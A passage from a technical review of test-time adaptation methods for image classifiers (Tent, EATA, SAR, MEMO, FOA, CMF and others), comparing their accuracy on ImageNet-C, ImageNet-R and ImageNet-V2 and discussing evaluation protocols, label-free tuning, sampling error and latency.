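Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch of layer $i$'s class token (the vector a vision transformer uses to summarise the image), and $\mu_i^S$ and $\sigma_i^S$ are the same quantities on clean images. FOA outputs the best-scoring candidate's predictions and shifts the distribution towards the prompts that did well. A batch therefore benefits from its own search, whereas in Tent it benefits only from earlier batches. Niu and colleagues added the penalty because entropy alone was an unreliable signal on badly corrupted images and could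 lead the search to trivial solutions.

FOA also shifts the final class token. It keeps a running average of that vector over the test stream, subtracts this average from the clean mean, and adds a multiple of the difference to each image's vector. This resembles the mean correction in BN adaptation, applied at one point in a transformer. NEO, a simpler method that *Tempora* tested, subtracts a running mean of the features before classification.

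FOA needs a small set of clean, unlabelled images, about 32 for ImageNet. It also needs a shift that moves the average features of a batch in a consistent direction, because its penalty and final correction both act on averages. ImageNet-V2 was collected to resemble the original ImageNet photographs, so its average features presumably differ little from those of the clean images, which would leave FOA little to correct.

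### MEMO: one image, many copies

MEMO needs no stream at all. It makes many altered copies of one image and, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes it, minimises the entropy of the average prediction over them:

$$\bar p(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p(a_b(x)),\qquad \min_\Theta H(\bar p(x))$$

where $a_b$ is the $b$-th random alteration. Averaging before taking the entropy makes disagreement costly. Suppose two copies get the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each has an entropy of 0.33, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has 0.69. The network can lower the loss only by giving the copies the same confident answer.

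In Niu and colleagues' 2023 experiments, MEMO made 64 copies of each image with AugMix, updated the entire network and restored it after every image. Because of this reset, its accuracy doesn't depend on the order, mixture or class balance of the stream, but it also can't build on what it learned from earlier images. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, MEMO raised the accuracy of a ViT-Base from 29.9% to 39.1% and that of a batch-normalised ResNet-50 from 18.0% to 23.9%. BN adaptation reaches 33.5% on the same ResNet-50 when it has a batch of similar images.

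Adaptation requires a lot of computation. The table shows how much Niu and colleagues measured when processing 50,000 images with Gaussian noise on a group-normalised ResNet-50, using one V100 graphics processor.

| Method | Parameters updated | Clean images needed | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | normalisation scales and shifts | none | 50,000 | 50,000 | 110 |
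| EATA | normalisation scales and shifts | 2,000, unlabelled | 50,000 | 26,196 | 114 |
| SAR | the same, without the top layers | none | 62,710 | 25,420 | 115 |
| MEMO | all | none | 3,250,000 | 3,200,000 | 55,980 |

MEMO took about 15.5 hours on a test set that Tent finished in under two minutes. At the same speed, MEMO would take about 2.3 hours on ImageNet-A.

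## Setting up a fair comparison

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, Tent reached 42.9% accuracy in the *Tempora* experiments. It reached only 31.4% in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024), even though Cygert and colleagues chose Tent's settings using the test labels, which should raise its accuracy. The source models were almost equally accurate, at 18.2% and 18.0%, so the difference most likely comes from the protocol. The *Tempora* runs used batches of 64 and reset the model before each corruption. Cygert and colleagues used batches of 10 and ran the corruptions one after another, apparently without a reset.

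### Choices that move the scores

The source weights affect results even when the architecture stays the same. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) applied entropy minimisation to two ResNet-50s, one trained normally on ImageNet and one trained with heavy data augmentation. On ImageNet-C, mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 51.6% for the ordinary network and from 53.6% to 42.6% for the augmented one. The augmented network had lower error before and after adaptation, but its error fell by less than half as much. A method tested on one of these networks therefore can't be ranked against a method tested on the other.

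Rusak and colleagues also checked that their source models reproduced the published scores before adapting anything. This check takes little effort and catches problems. Before adaptation, the ResNet-50 of Cygert and colleagues scores 58.7% on ImageNet-V2, while the one in *Tempora* scores 63.2%. Both score 36.2% on ImageNet-R, so the weights are probably the same and the gap probably comes from the ImageNet-V2 files or the image preprocessing. MEMO, with its best settings, raises the 58.7% to 63.2%, the same score the *Tempora* model gets without adaptation.

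Batch size can change which method performs best. Cygert and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-R, using the test labels to choose the best settings for each batch size. The source model scores 36.2%.

| Method | Batch 10 (%) | Batch 32 (%) | Batch 64 (%) | Batch 128 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | 38.9 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| EATA | 43.1 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 47.4 |
| SAR | 41.9 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
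| MEMO (one image at a time) | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.8 |

MEMO beats Tent at batch size 10, but Tent does better at batch sizes of 32 and above. Most of Tent's improvement comes between 10 and 32, where the batch statistics become much less noisy.

Results also depend heavily on whether a run is online or episodic. Tent, for example, loses its whole advantage over BN adaptation if the model resets after every batch. Papers use these terms differently. *Tempora* calls its evaluation episodic because the model resets between corruptions, but updates carry over from batch to batch within a corruption, so those runs are online in the terminology used here.

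A comparison should also report how many passes each method makes over the test set. In the online setting, the model sees each image once. Rusak and colleagues instead let the model adapt for several epochs, or complete passes. Their entropy minimisation reaches 45.3% on ImageNet-C at severity 5, against 42.9% for the single pass in *Tempora*, although the settings also differ in other ways. More passes can also lower accuracy. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-R stream ten times, Tent with settings tuned on ImageNet-C fell from 38.9% to 20.2%, far below the source model. Multi-pass scores should go in a separate column, because a deployed classifier usually has to classify an image the first time it sees it.

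A class mask has to apply to the source model and to every adapted model, or part of the gain will come from the easier task. The mask's position in the code also matters, because it can change which images the method learns from. Suppose the network gives an ImageNet-R image 0.3 for lynx and 0.1 for fox, and divides the remaining 0.6 evenly among 300 classes that ImageNet-R doesn't contain. The entropy over all 1,000 outputs is 4.32, so EATA and SAR discard the image under their usual threshold of $0.4\ln 1000=2.76$. If the mask is applied first, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy drops to 0.56, and the image takes part in the update. The predicted class is lynx in both cases.

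If the mask comes before the filter, the threshold can drop to 2.12, the value for 200 classes, or stay at 2.76, which also admits images whose probability is spread evenly over 9 to 15 classes. Neither value is necessarily better, and a comparison can use either one as long as it reports the choice and applies the same rule to every method that has such a filter.

Batch size also changes the number of updates. Reducing it from 64 to 10 raises the number from 118 to 750 on ImageNet-A, from 157 to 1,000 on ImageNet-V2, from 469 to 3,000 on ImageNet-R and from 782 to 5,000 on one ImageNet-C corruption. Each update then uses noisier statistics. If a method gains little on ImageNet-V2 and a lot on ImageNet-C, running it on only 10,000 images of the ImageNet-C corruption, as many as ImageNet-V2 has, can show whether stream length is the reason.

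The last batch is usually incomplete. It has 12 images on ImageNet-A and 16 on ImageNet-V2, which is too few to estimate batch statistics well. The *Tempora* runs drop the last batch on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-V2, those 16 images can change the score by at most 0.16 points, but some reported gains there are also tiny.

### Choosing settings without labels

Every method that learns has at least a learning rate to set. Someone deploying the classifier has no test labels, so they can't try ten learning rates and keep the most accurate one. If researchers, who do have the labels, tune on them, the reported accuracy is an upper limit on what a user could get. This tuning also helps methods with many settings more than methods with few, because there are more combinations to try.

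Rusak and colleagues propose tuning on the four hold-out corruptions of ImageNet-C at all five severities. They then reuse the chosen settings on every other large dataset, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, without touching them again. Even the loss function counts as a setting. Besides entropy they tried robust pseudo-labelling, which treats the model's own most probable class $i$ as the label and trains on

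$$\ell(x)=\frac{1-p_i(x)^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary training loss, $-\log p_i$. With a larger $q$, wrongly labelled images with low probability have less effect on the parameters. On the hold-out corruptions, robust pseudo-labelling reached a mean corruption error of 48.9%, compared with 50.0% for entropy minimisation.

Careful tuning reduced error about as much as a new method did. On the 15 test corruptions, entropy minimisation with these settings had a mean corruption error of 51.6%. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, the same network had an error of 53.5% with Tent, which uses the same loss, and 51.2% with EATA. They credit the difference from Tent to model selection, but one of the settings they tuned was when to stop adapting, so extra passes may have contributed.

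A learning rate chosen on speckle noise may not suit images of tattoos and plush toys. Cygert and colleagues tested this and several other ways of choosing settings. They ran seven methods on five datasets, including ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, with batches of 10 and three repeats. They tried eight combinations of learning rate (four values from 0.001 down to 0.0000156) and momentum for every method except LAME, which only adjusts the network's outputs and has no learning rate. For SAR and EATA, they also tried eight randomly drawn combinations of thresholds and other settings.

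They then compared rules for picking one combination:

- Source accuracy: keep the combination that, after adaptation, does best on labelled images from the source dataset.
- Accuracy on another dataset: keep whatever works best on ImageNet-C, following Rusak's approach, or on CIFAR-100-C when ImageNet-C is itself the target.
- Entropy: keep the combination with the most concentrated predictions.
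- Consistency: keep the one whose predictions change least when the images are blurred, cropped or recoloured.
- Neighbourhood density: keep the one that places test images in dense clusters with the same predicted class.
- 100 labels: label 100 random test images and keep the most accurate combination on those.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five datasets, which is 44.2% for the unadapted models. AdaContrast trains the whole network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image.

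| Selection rule | Tent (%) | EATA (%) | AdaContrast (%) | MEMO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All test labels | 48.3 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| 100 test labels | 47.5 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| Source accuracy | 46.7 | 47.3 | 51.2 | 48.4 |
| Accuracy on another dataset | 48.0 | 46.2 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Consistency | 47.1 | 46.7 | 20.7 | 47.7 |
| Neighbourhood density | 42.8 | 41.0 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
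| Lowest entropy | 16.4 | 13.5 | 48.8 | 47.3 |

Choosing settings by lowest entropy works very badly for Tent and EATA, because a model that has collapsed onto one class has almost no entropy. Choosing by consistency fails in the same way for AdaContrast, whose loss rewards consistent predictions. In general, a rule that measures what the method already optimises can't distinguish success from collapse. EATA is the second-best of the seven methods when its settings are chosen using all the test labels, but Tent beats it under four of the five label-free rules. Much of EATA's advantage therefore depends on being able to find its best settings. The choice of rule makes little difference to MEMO, presumably because it resets after every image and has no time to drift.

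A hundred labels were enough to come within about 1.5 points of the best settings for all four methods in the table, even though 100 images measure a single accuracy only to within about 5 points. This works because all the combinations of settings run on the same images, and choosing well mostly means avoiding the combinations that collapse, which are tens of points worse.

The evidence supports transferring settings from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-R under some conditions. With batches of 10, the transferred settings were the best available for Tent, EATA and SAR. With batches of 64, they lowered EATA's accuracy by 4.2 points (42.8% against 47.0%) and Tent's by 2.6. With a stream ten times longer, they caused Tent's accuracy to fall to 20.2%. EATA with settings from CIFAR-100-C reached only 14.6% on ImageNet-C, below the source model's 18.0%. The proposal by Rusak and colleagues therefore seems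 sound if the tuning run uses the same backbone, batch size and stream length as the real one. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, it would also make sense to restrict the hold-out images to each dataset's 200 classes, so that the mask and the entropy threshold are tuned under the conditions in which they will be used, though none of the three studies tried this.

### Gain and share of error removed

With accuracies in per cent, the two measures are

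$$\text{gain}=A_{\text{adapted}}-A_{\text{source}},\qquad \text{share of error removed}=\frac{A_{\text{adapted}}-A_{\text{source}}}{100-A_{\text{source}}}$$

The gain is how many more images out of 100 the model gets right after adaptation. The share is the gain divided by the number out of 100 it got wrong before adaptation. The reference for the four real-image datasets is the gain and share on ImageNet-C, calculated from the results in *Tempora* (ResNet-50, severity 5, average of 15 corruptions), where the source model's error rate is 81.8%.

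| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Share of error removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 18.2 | – | – |
| NEO | 22.1 | 4.0 | 5 |
| BN adaptation (AdaBN) | 31.7 | 13.6 | 17 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 24.7 | 30 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 26.0 | 32 |
| ETA | 48.4 | 30.2 | 37 |
| DeYO | 48.8 | 30.6 | 37 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 31.0 | 38 |

For ETA the calculation is 48.35 − 18.16 = 30.19 points, and 30.19 / 81.84 = 37%.

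The gain in points and the share of error removed can lead to different conclusions. On the same corruptions, ETA raises the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 55.5% to 68.4%. This gain of 12.9 points is well under half of the ResNet-50's, but it removes 29% of the error, which isn't so far from the ResNet-50's 37%. The transformer had fewer errors to correct. When the source models differ this much, the share is the better comparison, but it counts every error as removable, and some errors on ImageNet-V2 are images with a wrong label. It also magnifies noise when the source model is already accurate. One point is 2.7% of the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-V2, where it gets 36.8% wrong, but only 1.2% on ImageNet-C.

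### Sampling error, pairing and seeds

A test set is a sample of the images that somebody could have collected, so its accuracy has a sampling error. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ images the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 63% accuracy on the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.63\times0.37/10000}=0.0048$, or about 0.5 points, so a 95% interval extends about 1 point either side. The standard error is 0.3 points for a model with 36% accuracy on the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R, and 0.5 points for a model with 28% accuracy on ImageNet-A.

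These figures are too pessimistic for a gain, because both models see the same images. Most images that the source model finds easy are easy for the adapted model too, and those cancel out. Only the images on which the two disagree matter. If adaptation fixes $b$ images and breaks $c$, the gain in points is $100(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{100}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

BN adaptation scores 0.57 points below the source model on ImageNet-V2 in *Tempora*, a net loss of about 57 images. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.68 points, so the loss looks like noise. But if adaptation had fixed 270 images and broken 327, the paired standard error would be 0.24 points, and the loss would be more than twice that. The two accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which case holds. Papers should report the two counts, $b$ and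 $c$, which takes one line of code. *Tempora*'s per-batch logs at least allow a batch-by-batch comparison.

The seed sets the order of the stream, which determines which images share a batch and which updates come early. Running ten seeds shows how much this order affects the results, but averaging over them doesn't reduce the sampling error, because all ten runs use the same images.

*Tempora* reports scores from one seed, on the grounds that variation between seeds is negligible. This seems right except when a method collapses. Rusak and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.04 points in mean corruption error for entropy minimisation over repeated runs on the hold-out corruptions. But in *Tempora*, Tent on a ViT-B/16 gets 2.4% on the fog corruption, where the source model gets 65.7%. This one result lowers Tent's average over the 15 corruptions by 4.2 points, and a single seed doesn't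 show whether Tent always collapses there or only for some data orders. When Cygert and colleagues ran EATA three times on ImageNet-R, with batches of 64 and settings chosen by lowest entropy, it averaged 19.0% with a standard deviation of 19.6, so evidently some runs collapsed and others didn't.

### Counting the time

All the scores so far assume that the next batch waits until the method has finished with the current one. *Tempora* drops this assumption. A ResNet-50 on an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card takes about 39 milliseconds to classify a batch of 64 images. Tent takes 97 milliseconds, 41 to give its predictions and 56 to compute the gradient and update the model afterwards.

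In the strictest test, a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as the source model can process them. Memory holds only the newest batch, so if a method is still updating when another arrives, the batch waiting in memory is lost and its images count as unclassified. Useful accuracy is the fraction of batches classified times the accuracy on those batches. On ImageNet-R, Tent classifies 41.5% of the batches with 41.1% accuracy, for a useful accuracy of 17.0%. The source model's is 36.1%, and Tent would need 87% accuracy on the batches it classifies to match it.

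Slower arrivals help. The table gives useful accuracy on ImageNet-R for a ResNet-50, by the time between batches.

| Time between batches | Source model (%) | BN adaptation (%) | Tent (%) | ETA (%) | SAR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39.9 ms | 36.1 | 37.4 | 17.0 | 18.1 | 8.6 |
| 56.4 ms | 36.2 | 39.6 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| 79.8 ms | 36.2 | 39.6 | 34.5 | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| 112.8 ms | 36.2 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 24.7 |
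| 159.6 ms | 36.2 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 34.8 |

Tent and ETA are worth using only when they have more than twice the source model's time per batch. SAR, which computes two gradients, still performs worse than the source model when given four times as long. BN adaptation takes almost no extra time and performs best among the methods shown at the three fastest rates.

Tent's result depends on the rule for missed batches. Alfarra and colleagues, whose 2024 protocol *Tempora* revises, let a second, unadapted copy of the model answer them. With that fallback, Tent's 41.1% on the batches it handles and the source model's 36.2% on the rest would average about 38%, slightly better than no adaptation. But the second copy has to run without slowing the first, which may not be possible on a phone or a camera. In the single-model version of their protocol, a method that finishes just after a batch arrives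 has to wait for the next one. On ImageNet-C, this cut the share of batches that BN adaptation answered from 97% to 50%, although BN adaptation takes only 2.4 milliseconds longer than the source model.

*Tempora* has two more ways of accounting for time. One is for a user who waits for each answer. No batch is lost, but a correct answer loses value with delay, and its value halves when the total wait reaches a chosen limit. On ImageNet-R, Tent roughly matches the source model at a limit of 400 milliseconds (36.3% against 36.2%) but is far behind at 100 milliseconds (21.6% against 36.1%).

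The other gives each method a fixed budget of extra computing time, after which the model stops adapting and classifies the remaining images as it is. With a budget of one second, Tent adapts on under 4% of the ImageNet-R batches and then gets 0.5% of the remaining images right, which is chance level for 200 classes. This is largely an artefact of the implementation, because Tent's code discards the stored normalisation statistics and adapts on too few batches before the freeze to replace them. When *Tempora* kept the stored statistics for ETA, ETA's score on one ImageNet-C corruption (impulse noise) under the same budget rose from 0.5% to 22.7%. With a budget of 16 seconds, Tent recovers to 42.3% on ImageNet-R. When a model is adapted for a while and then frozen, it is worth checking which statistics the frozen model uses.

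## Results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Without time limits, adaptation improves a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by about 3 to 10 points, depending on the method, which is much less than on ImageNet-C. A ViT-B/16 is far more accurate before adaptation and gains up to 7 points on ImageNet-R and around 5 on ImageNet-Sketch. Scores for the same method vary between papers by about as much as the methods differ from one another, so the size of the gains is clearer than the ranking of the methods.

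### BN adaptation on ImageNet-R

Schneider and colleagues discarded the stored statistics of a ResNet-50 ($N=0$) and computed new ones on batches of 2,048 test images, which lowered its error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 59.9%. They then did the same with seven networks trained for robustness. Stylized ImageNet gives the training photographs the textures of paintings, and adversarial noise training adds noise chosen to be as harmful as possible. AugMix blends several altered copies of each photograph, and DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through an image-processing network with perturbed weights.

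| Training | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Gain (points) | Share of error removed (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 59.9 | 3.9 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 58.6 | 54.2 | 4.4 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial noise | 61.0 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 5 | 7.6 |
| Adversarial noise + Stylized ImageNet | 53.8 | 52.0 | 1.8 | 3 | 5.4 |
| AugMix | 59.0 | 55.8 | 3.2 | 5 | 11.4 |
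| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 52.5 | 5.3 | 9 | 8.6 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.2 | 48.9 | 4.3 | 8 | 6.4 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 3.9 | 8 | 5.1 |

On ImageNet-C, robust training reduces the benefit of BN adaptation. The seven robust networks gain 7.5 points on average, against 11.5 for the ordinary one, presumably because the two methods correct some of the same errors. On ImageNet-R the seven gain 3.7 points on average and the ordinary network 3.9, so there the benefits of the two methods mostly add up. The network trained with both noise and style is an exception, and it's not obvious why, since the network trained with style alone gains more from adaptation than the ordinary one.

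Robust training also does more for ImageNet-R than adaptation does. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reaches 46.8% accuracy without adaptation, slightly more than the best adapted score for an ordinary ResNet-50 in *Tempora*, 46.0%. Adding BN adaptation to the robust network raises its accuracy to 51.1%. When the source model can be chosen, it makes sense to choose it before considering adaptation methods.

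Changing the normalisation layers also recovers part of the loss. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and its unadapted error on ImageNet-R was 61.2%, between the ordinary network's errors before and after adaptation. A version without normalisation layers, trained with an initialisation called Fixup, did worse than the ordinary network, at 65.0%.

BN adaptation needs bigger batches on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. With $N=0$, about 8 images were enough to beat the source model on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-R the ResNet-50 improved only when the batch had more than 32. A simple model that Schneider and colleagues propose helps to explain this. It treats a channel as a plain normal distribution and ignores everything else about the network. If the layer uses statistics from $n$ test images, the expected squared distance from the true test statistics is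 at least roughly $\sigma_t^2/n$. If the layer keeps the stored statistics, the squared distance is $(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_s)^2$. Setting the two equal gives the batch size at which adaptation starts to pay:

$$n^*\approx\frac{\sigma_t^2}{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_s)^2}$$

If only the mean moves, and it moves by 0.35 standard deviations, $n^*$ is about 8. If it moves by half as much, $n^*$ is four times as large, about 32. So a shift that moves the channel statistics only a little can still be worth correcting, but the batch has to be large enough that sampling noise doesn't swamp the correction. (Real channels average over many positions in each image, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally.)

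*Tempora* measured 39.6% accuracy for BN adaptation on ImageNet-R with batches of 64, a gain of 3.4 points. Schneider and colleagues gained 3.9 points with 2,048 images, so there is little reason to make a user wait for such a large batch.

### Methods that learn from the stream

*Tempora* has the best-matched comparison of learning methods on ImageNet-R. It runs them all on the same ResNet-50 with batches of 64, one pass over the data and each method's default settings. The source model scores 36.2%. The last two columns compare each method's gain on ImageNet-R with its gain on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

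| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) | Gain (points) | Share of error removed (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | ImageNet-R gain ÷ ImageNet-C gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BN adaptation | 39.6 | 3.4 | 5 | 13.6 | 0.25 |
| Tent | 42.1 | 5.9 | 9 | 24.7 | 0.24 |
| SAR | 42.9 | 6.7 | 11 | 26.0 | 0.26 |
| ETA | 44.5 | 8.3 | 13 | 30.2 | 0.27 |
| DeYO | 45.5 | 9.3 | 15 | 30.6 | 0.30 |
| CMF | 46.0 | 9.8 | 15 | 31.0 | 0.32 |

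The methods rank in the same order on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, and each gains between a quarter and a third as much on ImageNet-R as on ImageNet-C. On this evidence, a method that handles corruption well also handles renditions well, but the differences between methods have different causes on the two datasets.

On ImageNet-C, Tent's entropy minimisation adds 11.2 points to BN adaptation, and ETA's selection of images adds another 5.5. On ImageNet-R, the two gains are smaller and nearly equal, at 2.5 points for entropy minimisation and 2.4 for selection. The relatively large contribution of selection makes sense because the source model misclassifies almost two thirds of the images, and an unfiltered update reinforces many of those mistakes.

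SAR also discards uncertain images, yet it gains only 0.8 points over Tent. Unlike ETA, it doesn't give more weight to confident images or skip redundant ones, and it doesn't update the last stage of the network. Its other features guard against collapse, but none of these scores looks like a collapse, so there was little for them to prevent.

DeYO's advantage over ETA is larger on ImageNet-R (1.0 points) than on ImageNet-C (0.4), even though its patch-shuffling test seemed poorly suited to images such as origami animals. A likely reason is that a rendition usually keeps an object's outline but changes its texture, so predictions that survive shuffling are less reliable because they rest on texture.

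CMF finishes first with the most elaborate update. As *Tempora* describes it, CMF works on each batch in this order:

1. Keep only images whose predictions have low entropy and differ from a running estimate of the class distribution.
2. Make a randomly altered copy of each remaining image and run the copies through the network.
3. Take a gradient step on two losses, one that stands in for the entropy and one that penalises disagreement between the image and its copy.
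4. Pull a second, hidden set of weights back towards the source model, then move it towards the weights from step 3. The size of this move grows with the accumulated variance of the predictions.

The last step resembles a Kalman filter, a standard way of combining a prior expectation with a noisy measurement. It limits drift without the sudden resets that SAR uses. CMF is slower than ETA and DeYO, taking 160 milliseconds per batch on a ResNet-50, against 98 for ETA and 130 for DeYO. Its lead over DeYO on ImageNet-R is 0.5 points, or about 150 of the 30,000 images, in a single run, so I would not choose between the two on that basis alone.

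In the experiments of Cygert and colleagues, MEMO reaches 40.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, a gain of 4.6 points. BN adaptation gains less on ImageNet-R but is far ahead of MEMO on ImageNet-C. MEMO removes about 7% of the ResNet-50's error on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, but this similarity is partly luck, since the two figures come from different papers and Cygert and colleagues chose MEMO's settings with the test labels. Because MEMO resets after every image, mixing tattoos with plush toys in one stream does not lower its accuracy.

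### ImageNet-R with a vision transformer

A ViT-B/16 classifies 59.5% of ImageNet-R correctly before any adaptation, 13.5 points more than the best adapted ResNet-50 in the last table. Architecture is only part of the reason, because the ViT was also trained on more data. Niu and colleagues describe their ViT-Base as trained on ImageNet, but the name of the weights file they link to shows that it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the full collection of roughly 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. The ResNet-50 was trained only on the 1,000-class set.

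The table combines the transformer scores from the two papers. A dash means that the paper didn't report that method on ImageNet-R or that its score isn't part of this comparison.

| Method | *Tempora* (%) | Gain (points) | Niu and colleagues (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 59.5 | – | 59.5 | – |
| LAME | – | – | 59.0 | −0.5 |
| T3A | – | – | 58.0 | −1.5 |
| Tent | 62.2 | 2.7 | 63.9 | 4.4 |
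| SAR | 62.2 | 2.7 | 63.3 | 3.8 |
| CoTTA | – | – | 63.5 | 4.0 |
| FOA | – | – | 63.8 | 4.3 |
| ETA | 65.6 | 6.1 | – | – |
| CMF | 66.2 | 6.7 | – | – |
| SHOT-IM | 52.7 | −6.8 | – | – |

T3A keeps the network's features fixed and replaces its final classifier with class prototypes built from test images. CoTTA trains the whole network to match the predictions of a teacher, which is a slowly moving average of the network's own weights. When prediction confidence is low, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies of the image. CoTTA resets a random 1% of the weights to their source values at each step.

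ETA removes 15% of the transformer's error and CMF 17%, compared with 13% and 15% on the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 gains more in percentage points, but it also starts with about 1.5 times as many errors. Relative error reduction is the fairer measure, and by that measure the two backbones benefit about equally from ETA and CMF. Tent and SAR are weaker on the transformer, where they remove 7% each, against 9% and 11% on the ResNet-50. A transformer has no stored batch statistics to replace, so Tent and SAR start from the source model and their whole gain comes from learning. On the ResNet-50, new statistics account for more than half of Tent's gain.

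SHOT-IM does real damage. Its loss is the average entropy of the individual predictions minus the entropy of the average prediction:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)-H\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)$$

The second term is meant to prevent collapse. If a network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for two images, the loss is 0. If it predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, the loss drops to −0.37. The loss is therefore lower when predictions are confident and differ across the batch. MEMO penalises this kind of disagreement, but between copies of one image. SHOT-IM uses this loss to update every weight of the feature extractor.

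SHOT-IM also lowers the same transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 55.5% to 52.8%, so the 6.8-point loss is not specific to ImageNet-R. On the contrast corruption, accuracy falls to 1.6%. With a ResNet-50, SHOT-IM does about as well as Tent on ImageNet-C. *Tempora*'s tests with a limited time budget show that the transformer's first few updates help and later ones undo the benefit. If SHOT-IM stops adapting after about 16 batches of an ImageNet-C corruption, accuracy over the whole stream is 58.7%, which beats the source model. Accuracy is 55.2% if it adapts for roughly 270 batches and 52.8% if it adapts over the full stream. ImageNet-R has 469 batches, enough for the same drift. *Tempora* ran every method with its default settings, and SHOT-IM was designed for a setting where the whole test set is available in advance. A smaller learning rate or an early stop might well prevent the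 loss.

All the scores in the two method tables come from a single pass over the test images, as do those of Schneider and colleagues. FOA processes each image in only one batch, but it runs that batch through the network 28 times, once for each candidate prompt. At the speeds that Niu and colleagues measured on an Nvidia RTX 3090, FOA would take about 34 minutes for ImageNet-R and Tent would take under 3, though their accuracy is practically the same.

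Rusak and colleagues' protocol allows several passes, and their headline error on ImageNet-R, 17.4%, is far lower than any result above. They used EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network trained with a huge set of additional unlabelled images. This network is much more accurate on renditions even before adaptation, so 17.4% is a good final score but weak evidence of how much adaptation contributes. Comparing it with CMF's 54.0% error on a ResNet-50 would mix the effects of the backbone, the number of passes and the method.

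### Why the same method scores differently

There are three reported scores for EATA or ETA on ImageNet-R with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. The setups are similar and differ mainly in how the experimenters chose the settings.

| Method | Settings tuned on ImageNet-C (Cygert and colleagues) (%) | Default settings (*Tempora*) (%) | Settings tuned on ImageNet-R labels (Cygert and colleagues) (%) |
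| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | 40.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 |
| EATA / ETA | 42.8 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| SAR | – | 42.9 | 45.0 |

EATA's three scores span 4.2 points, more than the 3.9 points between Tent and CMF in *Tempora*. A paper can therefore make its own method look better than EATA, without any dishonesty, by tuning that method and copying EATA's settings. EATA still beats Tent within each column, so the order of those two seems safe. Smaller differences, such as those among ETA, DeYO and CMF, could change if all three were tuned with equal care.

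The transformer scores disagree for another reason. Tent reaches 63.9% in one paper and 62.2% in the other, and SAR 63.3% and 62.2%, although the source model scores 59.5% in both. The weights are almost certainly the same, because the unadapted accuracies on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C agree to within 0.1 points. The settings for Tent must also be close, because its scores agree to within 0.4 points on 14 of the 15 corruptions. (The exception is snow, where Tent gets 54.3% in one paper and 59.9% in the other. It collapses on fog in both.)

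The remaining candidates are whatever the two codebases do differently for ImageNet-R than for ImageNet-C, and the most obvious is the class mask. If one codebase applies the mask before computing the entropy and the other only when picking the predicted class, the source model scores the same in both, but Tent gets different gradients. Two details of the setup used by Niu and colleagues suggest that they apply the mask before computing the entropy. They define SAR's entropy threshold by the "number of task classes", and they halve the weight of FOA's statistics penalty on ImageNet-R alone, to balance it against an entropy term that would be smaller with 200 classes. This evidence is circumstantial, and a different image order could also change the scores. Running Tent both ways on the same stream would show within a few minutes whether the mask explains the difference.

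Even within one paper, scores on ImageNet-R vary more than those on ImageNet-C. Niu and colleagues tested a variant of FOA that compares the clean statistics with a running average over batches, instead of with the current batch alone. The average gives the newest batch a weight of $\beta$ and divides the remaining weight among the earlier batches.

| $\beta$ | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise (%) |
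| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| 0.2 | 56.8 | 61.4 |
| 0.3 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| 0.8 | 64.2 | 61.2 |
| 1.0 (current batch only) | 63.8 | 61.5 |

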